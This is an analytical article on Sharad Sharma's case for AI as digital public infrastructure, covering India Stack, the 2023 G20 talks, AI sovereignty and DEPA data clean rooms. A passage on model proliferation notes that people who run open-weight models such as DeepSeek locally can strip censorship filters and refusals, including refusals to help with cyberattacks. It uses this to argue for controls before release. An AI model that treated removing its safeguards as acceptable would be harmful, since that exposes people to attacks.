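# Sharad Sharma on Global South participation and AI as digital public infrastructure

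## Sharad Sharma, India Stack and the 2023 G20 presidency

Sharad Sharma is an Indian technologist who argues that countries outside the United States and China can avoid depending on foreign companies for artificial intelligence. He advises them to build the underlying technology as shared infrastructure, open to every firm and public agency, and to design it together with the law that governs it. His main evidence is India Stack, a set of Indian systems for identity, payments and data.

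Shared digital systems of this kind, on which governments and companies build services under common rules, are called digital public infrastructure (DPI). Sharma's public statements are mostly about India and data, and much less about compute (the specialised chips that train and run AI models) or the international institutions through which the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) might act together.

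According to *Sharad Sharma*, a short profile in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Sharma co-founded Teltier Technologies, a wireless infrastructure start-up that Cisco later bought, and held senior research posts at Yahoo, Symantec, Lucent and AT&T. In February 2013 he and others launched iSPIRT, a Bangalore think tank that grew out of NASSCOM, the trade body of India's software industry. iSPIRT was first meant to help Indian software product companies. Its hundreds of volunteers write proposals for ministries and regulators and guides for entrepreneurs. Within a few years, India Stack had become their main cause.

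Critics of the arrangement include the legal researcher Usha Ramanathan, who sees a conflict of interest in people who set the framework for Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, from inside government and then built private products on it. In 2017 Sharma admitted that he had anonymously trolled critics of Aadhaar, and apologised. Some key members left iSPIRT afterwards.

### Rajani and the three flows

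Sharma (2023) explained the idea to French readers in *Comment les technologies numériques publiques peuvent-elles servir la démocratie ?* ("How can public digital technologies serve democracy?"), published in September 2023 in the online review La Grande Conversation. The article distinguishes private technology from public technology, which is infrastructure on which everyone else can innovate, like railways or telephone networks. The state need not own this infrastructure, but Sharma asks for democratic control and for assurance that no company or small group of companies monopolizes the economic gains.

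Sharma's example is Rajani, a street-food seller so poor that she had to borrow every day, at exorbitant interest, to buy her ingredients. He and his colleagues wanted to get her a bank account, but a bank's fixed cost per customer was too high for someone with so little money.

The first layer of India Stack, which Sharma calls the "flow of people", lets Rajani prove who she is and sign documents online. Aadhaar ties a 12-digit number to a person's name, date of birth, gender, address, photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. Banks must check every new customer's identity, and with the electronic version of that check (e-KYC, for "know your customer"), the customer uses her fingerprint to release her details and photograph to the bank. Sharma puts the cost at 2 rupees, compared with 50 when a bank did the check itself. *The design of digital financial infrastructure*, by D'Silva, Filková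 and colleagues (2019) at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), gives an estimate of a fall from $15 to about $0.07. Both estimates show a large fall, but its size is uncertain, since Sharma's figures imply a 25-fold reduction and the BIS paper's more than 200-fold. Sharma also says Rajani can open her account "in a few seconds". D'Silva and colleagues report that under the 2019 rules she still had to appear before an approved agent, often a local shopkeeper, to open a full account, and that one large bank had cut the process from six days to an hour.

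The "flow of money" came next. Sharma writes that private payment networks had no economic interest in carrying Rajani's tiny transfers. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which began in 2016, is a common connection to bank accounts that lets a customer use one bank's app to pay instantly from an account at another. In its first three years, UPI carried more than 12 billion transactions, compared with 5 billion by credit card.

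The last layer, the "flow of information", gives Rajani control of her records. Sharma's example is DigiLocker, an online store where public bodies place verified documents that Rajani can then share, for example with a new bank. D'Silva and colleagues class DigiLocker with identity instead. Their third layer is the sharing of financial data with the customer's consent, which India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) handles. Under either definition, this layer was still limited when they wrote, with about 30 million people using DigiLocker, compared with 1.2 billion who had an Aadhaar number.

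That matters for Rajani because her problem was the price of credit. Records she can show to a competing lender might lower the interest she owes, but an account and a cheap way to pay do not, so her example depends most on the newest layer. World Bank survey data for 2021 suggest that formal credit still had limited reach. Of the 45% of Indian adults who had borrowed, fewer than a third had used a bank or other formal lender.

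### From 7% to 81%

Sharma's main claim is that the share of people with bank accounts rose from 7% to 81% in seven years, when a developing country like India would normally have needed 46. The 81% figure is correct to within a percentage point, but the 7% figure is wrong.

The World Bank's Findex surveys, the standard source, began in 2011, when 35% of Indian adults had an account. No survey exists for 2008, so D'Silva and colleagues estimated 27% for that year by projecting the 2011 figure backwards at the growth rate of commercial bank accounts. Even iSPIRT's *Fast-Tracking Inclusion*, on the think tank's website, puts the 2011 share at just over 30%. D'Silva and colleagues do report a single-digit share for 2008, but it is the 4% of Indians who had a passport, then the only all-purpose identity document. Whatever its origin, the 7% figure makes the rise 74 percentage points, rather than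 about 45 since 2011 or 53 since 2008.

The 46 years are a version of the BIS economists' figure of 47, which they call "one rough estimate". They fitted a line to account ownership and income per head in 121 countries in 2011. They then used the International Monetary Fund's April 2008 forecasts of Indian growth to estimate when India would be rich enough for the line to reach 80%, and got 2055. The 47 years therefore run from 2008 and from a base of about 27%, so they cannot be counted from a base of 7%. The method also assumes that account ownership rises with income in a poor country over decades as steeply as it does across countries at a single moment, an assumption that cheap mobile phones alone could break.

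India's achievement is still remarkable with the corrected figures. Coverage rose from 35% to 80% between 2011 and 2017, the largest gain of any of the 121 countries. That is between seven and eight percentage points a year, compared with the little over one that the fitted line implies.

It is harder to say how much of this DPI caused, because the 47 years include everything that income growth leaves unexplained. In August 2014 the government began the Jan Dhan scheme, a national drive to give every household a basic account, and public-sector banks opened hundreds of millions of accounts. Klapper, Singer and Ansar (2023), in *Country Brief India*, the World Bank's summary of its surveys, credit the scheme with much of the growth and add that the scheme relied on a government identity document. The drive does not explain all of the growth, though. Coverage had already reached 53% in the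 2014 survey, and CGAP, a financial-inclusion group at the World Bank, warned in *More accounts to more account activity in India* that this survey had probably missed the drive's full effect. So India was already gaining about six points a year before the drive, while Aadhaar enrolment was under way. UPI was still two years off, too late to account for most of the rise.

IDinsight, a research firm, surveyed 2,947 rural households in Andhra Pradesh, Rajasthan and West Bengal in the winter of 2017–18, and its sponsor, Omidyar Network (2018), published the main results. Of the account holders, 67% had opened their latest account using the printed Aadhaar letter as a paper identity card. Only 17% had used e-KYC, the electronic check behind Sharma's 2-rupee figure. A universal identity document probably did make the account drive faster, but e-KYC played a minor part, at least in these three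 states.

The 47-year comparison reached its widest audience through a World Bank document for the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies. The Bank credited Aadhaar "along with the Jan Dhan bank accounts and mobile phones" and wrote of a journey that "could have taken up to 47 years without DPIs", as quoted in The Week's *World Bank hails India's digital success story in G20 key document* (2023). In a further passage, reproduced in Bureaucrats India's *World Bank's big thumbs up to India's Digital Public Infrastructure*, the Bank called other policies "critical" too, including national programmes to expand account ownership. Sharma's essay does not include this qualification. The comparison is also not wholly independent of him, since D'Silva and colleagues thank him and two others at iSPIRT for "extensive collaboration" on their paper.

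### Dormant accounts and lost rations

Owning an account does not mean using it. Kohli (2018), in *Women & Banking*, drew early attention to the share of Indian accounts with no deposit or withdrawal in a year. *Cornerstone of People Centric Growth* (2026), in the government magazine New India Samachar, gives the ownership figure for the latest survey round, and Outlook Money's *Indian women still struggle to use financial services, says World Bank report* gives the inactivity figure.

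| Year | Adults with an account | Inactive share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 (estimate) | 27% | no data | D'Silva and colleagues |
| 2011 | 35% | no data | Klapper and colleagues |
| 2014 | 53% | 44% | Kohli |
| 2017 | 80% | 48% | Kohli |
| 2021 | 78% | 35% | Klapper and colleagues |
| 2024 | over 89% | 16% | New India Samachar; Outlook Money |

Nearly half the accounts were inactive at the time of Sharma's 81% figure. Use has improved considerably since then, but in the other developing economies an average of only 4% of accounts are inactive.

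The banks' own records look worse. Deccan Chronicle's *Every fourth PM Jan Dhan account inoperative, 5.72 cr have 0 balance* (2026) reports, from the finance ministry's reply to a freedom-of-information request, that about 154 million of 590 million Jan Dhan accounts (26%) were inoperative on 12 August 2026, and that 57 million had a zero balance. At public-sector banks, the inoperative share rose from 21% to 26% in the year to September 2025, according to The Wire's *Share of inoperative Jan Dhan accounts in public sector banks* (2025). The survey and bank figures need not conflict, because a woman who uses one account and has forgotten another counts as an active customer in a survey, while the bank counts her second account as inoperative.

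A failed identity check can do more harm than a dormant account. It can leave a family without food, because India's Supreme Court has allowed the government to require Aadhaar for subsidies and benefits (though not for opening a bank account). IDinsight found that 9.9% of households in Rajasthan missed their subsidised grain ration in a given month, 2.2% for reasons related to Aadhaar. In Andhra Pradesh only 1.1% missed it, but most of them (0.8% of all households) did so for reasons related to Aadhaar. Most recipients in both states still preferred the biometric system because they thought it prevented identity fraud.

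The most careful study, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), used randomised and natural experiments to follow the introduction of stricter biometric checks in Jharkhand's ration system. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost their benefits at some point during the reforms. The Wire, drawing on the same economists' work, reported that close to 88% of the ration cards the state had cancelled as "ghosts" belonged to genuine households. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) stress the less favourable finding that compulsory fingerprint checks alone had brought "pain without gain", much as they had found in an earlier study.

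This doesn't make Aadhaar a failure, but the same system that can bring a street vendor into banking can also shut a family out of the ration shop if officials are allowed to refuse people when the identity check fails. IDinsight asked for a reliable manual override. Sharma's essay mentions better delivery of welfare payments but not exclusion.

### The G20 in 2023

India held the G20 presidency in 2023 and used it to win recognition for DPI. Two Indian task forces worked on the subject. Amitabh Kant and Nandan Nilekani led the government's task force. Kant was India's chief G20 negotiator, and Nilekani was the software entrepreneur who had led the creation of Aadhaar. The other task force belonged to Think20, a network of think tanks that gives the G20 non-binding advice. Sharma chaired it with Anirban Sarma of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, according to Global Solutions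 Initiative's *TF-2* (2023).

The 21 members set out their recommendations in T20 India's *Our Common Digital Future*. They wanted public-private partnerships to build DPI on open standards, with no single body in control and possibly with independent institutions as stewards. They also asked for data protection law and "techno-legal" regulation, in which a system's design enforces part of the law. Their most concrete proposal was a permanent G20 working group on DPI that would draft common minimum principles, coordinate standards and assess risks.

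They wrote one sentence on AI, recommending that the G20 order further work on it in the coming year and consider the role of DPI in making the spread of new AI applications "more inclusive globally". In that sentence, DPI is a means of distributing AI that somebody else has built. On 31 July, the network merged its seven task forces' advice in T20 India's *Think20 India Communiqué* (2023). The chapter on DPI kept the working group but dropped the sentence on AI.

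The G20's digital economy ministers met in Bengaluru on 19 August. Their *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) described DPI as "a set of shared digital systems" that should be secure and interoperable and give fair access to public or private services across a whole society. It named digital identity, payments and consent-based data sharing as basic examples. The ministers welcomed a "voluntary and suggested" framework for building DPI and an Indian plan for an online repository of such systems. They only noted India's proposal for a One Future Alliance, which would help poorer countries with money and expertise. The measures they adopted did not include the working group. The document mentioned AI only in a list of topics that Brazil planned for its presidency the next year.

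The agreement is vague but was hard to reach. *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure* (Chaudhuri, 2023) recounts that in April officials expected a loosely worded paragraph at best, and that by June nineteen of the twenty delegations were coming round. To secure agreement, the text left countries a lot of leeway. It describes DPI as an "evolving concept", lets countries call it something else, and accepts proprietary software alongside open source. Chaudhuri, who then directed Carnegie India, a think tank that co-hosts a technology summit with India's foreign ministry, concedes that nobody can enforce the result but argues that DPI first needed a shared vocabulary. That is plausible for diplomacy, but a definition changes little for a country without the money or engineers to build such systems, and the ministers made no specific promises of funding.

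In New Delhi in September, the G20 leaders welcomed the framework and the repository and took note of the alliance. They addressed AI under a separate heading and did not connect it to digital public infrastructure. They reaffirmed the G20's 2019 AI principles and promised to work on international governance of AI, with attention to safety, human oversight, bias and privacy.

None of the 2023 texts, from Sharma's task force or from the governments, proposed shared models, a public pool of compute, common training data or any other form of AI as DPI. India, Brazil and South Africa later addressed DPI and AI together in the G20 Troika's *Declaration on Digital Public Infrastructure, AI and Data for Governance*. The declaration describes DPI "augmented by artificial intelligence", which again makes AI an addition to infrastructure like India Stack.

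## Sharma's case on AI power and a voice for developing countries

In February 2025 Sharma went further than the G20 texts and argued that a country can use public infrastructure to influence who holds power over AI. He was speaking on France 24 a few days before the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of international AI meetings that began in Britain.

### Client states or fireflies

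The presenter asked whether global regulation or the people who "move fast and break things" would win. Sharma instead described two ways AI could develop. It may become a source of state power, which he thinks the Chinese and the Americans would like. India, and "even France", would then need strategic autonomy to avoid becoming "client states of either side". Or AI may spread everywhere, like "hundreds and thousands of fireflies lighting up the sky".

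The presenter objected that people had promised the same of the internet, yet power had ended up in Silicon Valley. Sharma answered that the internet's public protocols cover only data packets, email and web pages, whereas India also made the flows of people, money and information public. In his 2023 essay, he had argued that internet providers were supposed to act as agents for the user or for the publisher, but the big platforms came to act for themselves once they controlled people's data and chose what people saw. He thought this problem was especially pressing in developing countries and gave the example of Free Basics, a Facebook project that he saw as an attempt to provide both the connection and the content.

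Sharma does not expect the fireflies to stay free by themselves. He says a digital market needs both public policy and public technology to shape it, just as clay on a potter's wheel needs two hands. He says Europe once led in public technology but let it dissipate.

This argument is stronger for the one of Sharma's two futures in which anyone can have a model. Control of the services built on the model would then matter most, and shared public systems with common rules could help with that. But those systems would give India no leverage over a foreign government that withheld chips or its best models, which is the case in which Sharma says India needs autonomy. In the interview, he offered data as India's leverage. He said India is "data rich even before it's economically rich", and he expects the next generation of AI to learn from health, education and financial records that no other country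 can yet open up on this scale.

The dependence Sharma fears is real. Ancenys and Baladi, writing for the Fondation France-Asie, report that 73% of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) came from the United States in 2025 and 15% from China. In a later talk to an Indian policy audience, *Triple Helix of R&D, Policy and Markets is Essential*, Sharma said he had warned for three years that India could become "the tech colony of the US or a trade colony of China". He said members of the Delhi elite were now telling him that it would be both.

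A Hindustan Times article of April 2023 made a similar case, and IT for Change reprinted it as *An 'Atmanirbhar' AI Will Benefit India* (*atmanirbhar* means self-reliant). It is unclear whether Sharma co-wrote it, because the newspaper's web address names both him and Parminder Jeet Singh, a digital policy researcher, while the AI Now Institute, an American research group, credits only Singh. The article uses the example of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, which had shortlisted seven foreign companies to build AI for supervising banks. Contracts usually protect only personal data, so a foreign supplier could still learn the patterns in India's financial system, and the central bank might find the supplier's AI nearly impossible to remove later. The article calls this kind of dependence more "colonising" than industrial dependence, and recommends that the central bank build its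 own expertise, divide the work among several contractors and keep control of the whole.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete AI sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, and recommended "managed interdependence". Sharma's view is closer to this than his talk of colonies suggests. In the *Triple Helix* talk he rejected old-style self-sufficiency and said India could bring home only "the strategic part of the value chain".

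Sharma has sought allies mostly in France. The podcast Tech Mirror lists an article he wrote with Henri Verdier, then the French ambassador for digital affairs. iSPIRT's *#2 DPI & AI Indo-French Workshop*, the programme of a meeting that was to send recommendations to the Paris summit, lists both men among the organisers. Sharma told France 24 that India had kept alive an originally French philosophy of "digital commons". France is a rich G7 country, so this is a coalition of middle powers. It may suit India well, but it does not show how Kenya or Bangladesh would gain a say.

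### Techno-legal regulation

Asked whether AI kept him awake at night, Sharma said that it did. He thinks AI could lift many Indians out of poverty. Without enough safety provisions, though, he expects AI pornography, gambling and gaming to produce a "lost generation" of children, in a country that had 23 million births in the previous year. On jobs he conceded only that AI "could be" a destroyer. He was blunter in the *Triple Helix* talk, where he predicted that India would hit the middle-income trap in five to seven years, because AI and robotics undercut countries that sell cheap labour. (The trap is the point at which a country has become too expensive for routine work but cannot yet compete on technology.)

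The France 24 presenter also asked how India would avoid building a police state's dream. Sharma cited the Indian Supreme Court's unanimous ruling that privacy is a fundamental right, then turned to techno-legal regulation, which his Think20 task force had also recommended. His example was consent to share personal data. European law also relies on consent, but India's system records it electronically, so a person can limit it to particular data and withdraw it later, and an auditor can check what happened. He said the system was handling 120 million consents a year, and he expected 600 million by the end of 2025.

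Under the kind of regulation the 2023 essay describes, regulators and the builders of public systems keep talking, write the rules together and revise them as the technology changes. Sharma admits that these talks are difficult but believes they can work better than traditional regulation.

The method suits problems that arise inside a system that somebody runs. A company that needs a customer's electronic permission cannot easily pretend to have it. But an official with legal power to demand the same records doesn't need permission, so the customer's protection has to come from courts and legislation. The method also gives a lot of influence to the system's designers, who in India have included iSPIRT's own volunteers.

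India's government has adopted the term for AI. Subimal Bhattacharjee, a technology columnist, told ETV Bharat that the AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 take a "light-touch" approach based on voluntary measures, DPI and techno-legal methods. In JSA's *AI Summit 2026* (2026), the lawyer Akshaya Suresh describes an approach that combines legal instruments, regulatory oversight and technical enforcement built into the architecture, and that relies on existing law instead of a new AI act. The government has adopted only part of Sharma's idea, because his consent system pairs software with a data protection law, and voluntary guidelines give the software much less to enforce.

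### Can anyone control the spread of models?

Sharma told France 24 that it is a misconception that any regime could stop AI models from proliferating. A trained model is a set of weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone can copy those to a USB stick and pass them on. He used the Chinese model DeepSeek as his example. Its online service censors topics such as Tiananmen Square, but he said the controls sit in layers above the model, and people who install it on their own computers can remove them. This works for filters added on top of the model, but not for any bias that training has built into the weights.

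People who favour restricting dangerous models can accept everything Sharma says about the USB stick, because it can carry only weights that somebody has released or stolen. Until then, the model sits on the servers of one company, which needed many specialised chips to train it. A government can intervene at the chip supplier, during training or before release. If nobody can control a model after release, governments have more reason to be strict beforehand. His DeepSeek example also helps their case, because a user who can strip out censorship can also strip out a refusal to help with a cyberattack. A company can suspend an abusive customer of its online service, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Even a temporary restriction can be useful. If only trusted defenders have a model that finds software flaws, they can repair many of those flaws before attackers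 get an equivalent.

How much time a restriction gains depends on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). For ordinary uses, these figures support Sharma's case, since a ministry that can wait a few months gets nearly the best model available. They support it less for dangerous uses, because half a year is enough to fix a lot of software, though probably not enough to prepare a whole country.

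The gap is also short because some companies choose to publish their weights, and the leading open model in Raschka's account was Chinese. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. Chinese open models therefore remain available for now, but Beijing could tighten the terms. A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, which gives it some independence. But it can't be sure of getting the next model, and a few years of missed upgrades could bring back the client relationship that Sharma wants to avoid.

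Sharma's claim about USB sticks is also hard to reconcile with his hopes for techno-legal regulation. The operator of a payment network can enforce a rule by refusing a connection, but a model on a private computer has no such operator. If weights spread as freely as he says, India could still regulate app stores, payments and websites to keep AI pornography and gambling from children, but it could not regulate the models that produce them. He does not address this problem in the interview.

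### Google "on Indian terms"

Sharma's best evidence that DPI disperses power is UPI, the payment system in which he says Google is a big player "on Indian terms". The market is still very concentrated. PhonePe, which the American retailer Walmart controls, handled 45.1% of UPI transactions in October 2026, and Google Pay handled 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026). Their combined share of 77% was down from 85.1% two years earlier. Outlook Business reported that it first fell below 80% in May.

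Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. These two apps alone contribute about 3,050 points, down from about 3,670 in 2024. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

As a remedy, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, announced in November 2020 that no app would be allowed to handle more than 30% of transactions over a rolling three months, so at least four apps would have to share the market. An app at the limit must stop signing up new users but can keep serving existing ones. NPCI gave the apps already above the limit until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline to 2024 and again to 31 December 2026. Business Standard reported on 30 November that a third extension was likely, though NPCI had not decided.

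One reason for the delay is money. India plans to bring back a fee on some merchant payments, and smaller apps could spend the revenue on winning customers. VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026) reports that India postponed the fee until after Diwali. By the end of November, it had still not taken effect. PhonePe's leaders deny that there is a problem. Its chief executive, Sameer Nigam, argues that 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI and that nothing stops a rival from signing them up, and its technology chief, Rahul Chari, says that users can switch apps at will. Randeep Surjewala, an opposition politician, complained in Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026) that the government could have charged the dominant foreign companies $50–100 million a year to take part.

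Sharma is right about the rules of the network. Google had to build on a common Indian system, and a customer who leaves Google Pay keeps the same bank account and can still pay the same shops. This is an improvement over a closed network, where people who switch companies lose contact with everyone who stays. But open rules did not spread the market among many companies, and after six years NPCI has still not enforced its own limit. At the pace of the last two years, PhonePe would need more than 11 years to fall to 30%. In AI, the leading companies also have expensive models that rivals cannot easily copy, so common rules would probably spread power less than they have in payments.

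### Who controls the neutral third party?

In a 2023 essay, Sharma offered a safeguard against both monopoly and the state by dividing the digital economy among the market, the government and a third party that writes the standards and maintains the infrastructure. Because this third party is neutral and independent, he wrote, governments cannot use the infrastructure for undemocratic ends. This would also reassure other countries that adopted Indian systems. He conceded that neutrality is "difficult to ensure", since the third party must find the money to operate while remaining independent of both the state and the market.

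The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, does not fit this description. It is a government agency, although the law puts some useful limits on the government's control. Under UIDAI's *Aadhaar Act 2016* (2016), the central government appoints the chairperson, two part-time members and the chief executive, who must be a senior civil servant. It may also fund the authority. It can remove the chairperson or a member only on listed grounds, including abuse of position "in the opinion of the Central Government". Section 50, in Lawgist's *Aadhaar (Targeted Delivery of Financial and Other Subsidies, Benefits and Services) Act*, requires the authority to follow the government's written directions on policy, but not on technical or administrative matters. Under the same text, the government can take over the authority for up to six months in a public emergency, among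 other cases, after hearing its objections.

NPCI is formally further from the government. It is a not-for-profit company that describes itself as an initiative of the central bank and the Indian Banks' Association. Ten banks founded it with equal stakes, according to The India Forum's *To Whom is NPCI Accountable?*. But state-owned banks have held most of the shares. Their holdings add up to at least 58% in NPCI's *Shareholding Pattern as on 15th June 2020* (2020). Electronic Payments International later reported 67 shareholders, after NPCI had admitted new kinds of firm. The three largest were state-owned banks with 9.15% each.

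The public has little power to check how NPCI uses its position. India's Central Information Commission ruled that the company is outside the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand documents from public authorities. The India Forum argues that the commission ignored crucial points of law and that NPCI is plainly a public authority. If the commission is right, NPCI, which is majority-owned by state banks and sets the terms for Google and PhonePe, does not have the duty of openness that normally comes with state power.

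Sharma's safeguard is therefore still an aspiration, though none of this proves that the government has misused either body. Indian citizens have to rely on the courts and the privacy ruling, and a foreign government that adopted Indian-run systems would have to trust the Indian government. It could instead run its own copy under its own law, but it would then have to solve the problem of neutrality at home.

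### A seat at the table

Sharma thinks a country gains influence less through summits than by making technology that others need and cannot easily get elsewhere. In the *Triple Helix* talk he illustrated this with a story about the American economist Larry Summers choosing between France and Spain for the last place in the G20. Summers supposedly picked France because it supplied nuclear plants and aircraft, while Spain supplied olive oil. The story is doubtful, since Sharma dates the G20 to the 2008 financial crisis, but it began in 1999 and included every G7 member, France among them. He adds that the West would defend Taiwan for the chipmaker TSMC but not for Foxconn, a manufacturer with far larger revenue. If he is right, most developing countries have little to gain from a summit seat alone, because they have no company like TSMC.

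The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was a test of how much a developing country gains from a voice in AI diplomacy. India wrote the declaration. According to Brookings, the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing it, including China, the European Union and the rest of the G7. The United States had refused to sign the statement in Paris a year earlier. This was a diplomatic success for India, but American officials also used the summit to promote dependence on American technology. They presented new ways of financing exports of the "American stack" and a Tech Corps inside the Peace Corps to help countries use it.

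Defenders see the declaration as a change in who writes the rules. *From Panini to the AI stack*, a commentary in The Sangai Express, reports that people were already calling it the first major blueprint for AI governance from the Global South, and praises its focus on development and its techno-legal preference for "flexible guardrails over rigid compliance". The declaration probably has so many signatories largely because this flexibility commits them to little.

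Some critics had doubted the summit format beforehand. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) describes a series that began with safety and moved away from it, and in which each meeting was a struggle between the host's ambitions and the AI industry. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) found afterwards that nobody could agree on what "sovereignty" means, although almost everyone agreed that a few dominant companies should not control AI. This shared concern is close to Sharma's starting point. It gives developing countries an argument to use, but it does not provide them with chips, models or money.

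The United Nations has a wider membership but even less power over the technology. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all its member states and a scientific panel of 40 experts. It planned the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. A country with no AI industry has a right to speak in the dialogue, which it does not have in the G20, but the dialogue cannot oblige a company or a government to share a model.

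Sharma has worked through such forums, most directly as co-chair of the task force that asked the G20 for a permanent working group on DPI. Yet he proposed no international body for AI in the France 24 interview, the 2023 essay or the *Triple Helix* talk, and did not explain how poorer countries might bargain together. When the France 24 presenter asked whether India, France and others would go ahead if the United States refused to sign in Paris, Sharma talked about the systems India had already built.

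## Opening up data for AI training without handing it over

Sharma argues that data gives India leverage because the data needed to advance AI further is scarce. He told France 24 that companies built today's AI on public data, which everybody can access, so he expects the next advances to come from private records.

In iSPIRT's *Open House on DPI for AI #4*, Sharma and three other volunteers write that India has far more proprietary health data than the United States, but that this data is "frozen" in its current setup. They want small developers to have access to it as well as large ones, unlike under the agreements that Apple and Google are making with big American hospital chains. They admit that India is weak in capital and compute, but expect the data to attract capital. Another volunteer, Raj Shekhar, adds in iSPIRT's *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political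 economy* that shared privacy safeguards would help small firms, which cannot afford to build their own.

In a talk at Harvard, which the Mittal Institute's *Digital Public Goods and the AI Economy* summarises, Sharma blamed the freeze in data sharing on India's inability to enforce contracts quickly. A hospital keeps its records to itself because it would have little protection if a start-up resold them and the courts took years to act. Sharma said that only the United States and China had working markets for large datasets, and that India would join them "in the coming months".

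The post gives no figures for India's lead in health data. The number of patients is a poor measure of that lead because a model of cancer treatment needs digital records of each patient's outcome, and a privacy system can't supply outcomes that clinics didn't record.

### Consent for one person's records

DEPA began as a framework for sharing data with consent. iSPIRT conceived it in 2016, and NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a draft in August 2020. The first working version, the Account Aggregator system for financial data, started in 2021.

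Suppose Rajani, the street-food seller, wants a loan from a new lender. An account aggregator, a company that handles only the consent, shows her a request stating which records the lender wants, why and for how long. If she agrees, her bank sends the records to the lender, which has to respect her consent. The volunteers contrast this division of roles with Europe, where one company typically collects the data, asks for consent and enforces the terms.

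iSPIRT acknowledges in *DEPA Private Inferencing* that once the lender has the records, neither the customer nor her bank can see whether it also uses them to sell her other products or keeps them too long. Sharma calls the system auditable, but an auditor can verify what Rajani permitted much more easily than what the lender did with her records.

The size of the system is also uncertain. Sharma gave no source for his consent figures, and his forecast for the end of 2025 required fivefold growth within the year. Each consent covers passing on one person's records, so even 600 million consents would not show that institutions can train AI on their data together.

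### Training inside a clean room

Training a model can require millions of records, and the volunteers consider it impractical to ask each person. DEPA for AI Training is their alternative. iSPIRT illustrates it with three drug companies that are developing treatments for the same rare disease. Each has trial data on a few hundred patients, too few to train a good model of who responds to treatment. None wants to show its data to the others, and the patients agreed only to let the company that ran their trial use it. The system would work as follows:

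1. The drug companies register as data providers, the model builder as a data consumer, and a further company as the operator of the clean room.
2. They sign an electronic contract, a machine-readable agreement that sets out which data the model builder may use, for what purpose, with what privacy limits and for what payment.
3. Each drug company encrypts its data and uploads it to the confidential clean room. This runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the cloud company cannot look into.
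4. The processor produces an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software it is running. Only if this is the agreed software can the clean room decrypt the data.
5. The software combines the datasets and trains the model. Each training step spends part of a privacy budget, and the system logs the spending.
6. The trained model and the logs leave the clean room, but the data does not. Only the authorised model builder can decrypt the model.

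Ajay Kumar Sood, the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, describes this as the model travelling to the data. In the drug example, the data travels too, in encrypted form, and each company's protection depends on who can obtain the keys. In a related system for running finished models, a non-profit called Samyog operates the key service and approves the clean room's software. iSPIRT says even the service's administrators cannot access the private keys.

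All of this relies on the processor. Researchers have repeatedly broken the technology, which iSPIRT calls "battle-tested" because WhatsApp and Signal use it. In October 2025 academics published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They used it to extract secrets from protected environments on recent Intel and AMD processors, sometimes including the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can fake the proof in step 4.

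The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is hard to get in a large cloud company's data centre. But iSPIRT's system for running finished models also lets the company that wants the data host the clean room itself. This gives physical access to the company the clean room is supposed to keep out. Hospitals would be safer if they insisted on an independent host.

The clean room also cannot fully enforce the electronic contract. It can refuse a computation that the contract does not allow, but it cannot stop the model builder from later selling the finished model to an insurer. The hospital would then have to sue, and the logs would help it prove its case but would not speed up the courts. DEPA therefore solves only part of the problem that Sharma described at Harvard.

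### How much can a model reveal?

A model can memorise parts of its training data and reveal them later, even if nobody saw the data itself. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to the computation.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes a particular person's record. A randomised computation M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

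Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

Suppose 130 patients in the three companies' combined data had a certain side effect, and a researcher asks for that number. One patient can change the count by at most 1. For an epsilon of 0.5, the software adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/0.5 = 2. This distribution is a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. The answer is off by 2 on average, and by more than 6 only about one time in 20. The researcher might see 132, which is close enough for most purposes.

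The factor is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. If an insurer thought there was a 50% chance that a particular woman was among the 130, the answer could raise its estimate to at most 62%.

Privacy losses add up, so the system needs a budget. Four such queries have a combined epsilon of 2, so the factor rises to e^2, or about 7.4, and the insurer could be up to 88% sure. To keep the total at 0.5, the software would have to give each query an epsilon of 0.125 and increase the noise scale from 2 to 8. When the budget runs out, the system must refuse further queries.

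At each of the many training steps, the software calculates a gradient for each record, which is the adjustment to the model computed from that record. It caps the size of each gradient, adds the gradients up and adds noise to the sum before changing the model. The guarantee for training usually includes a second number, delta, a very small probability added to the right-hand side of the inequality.

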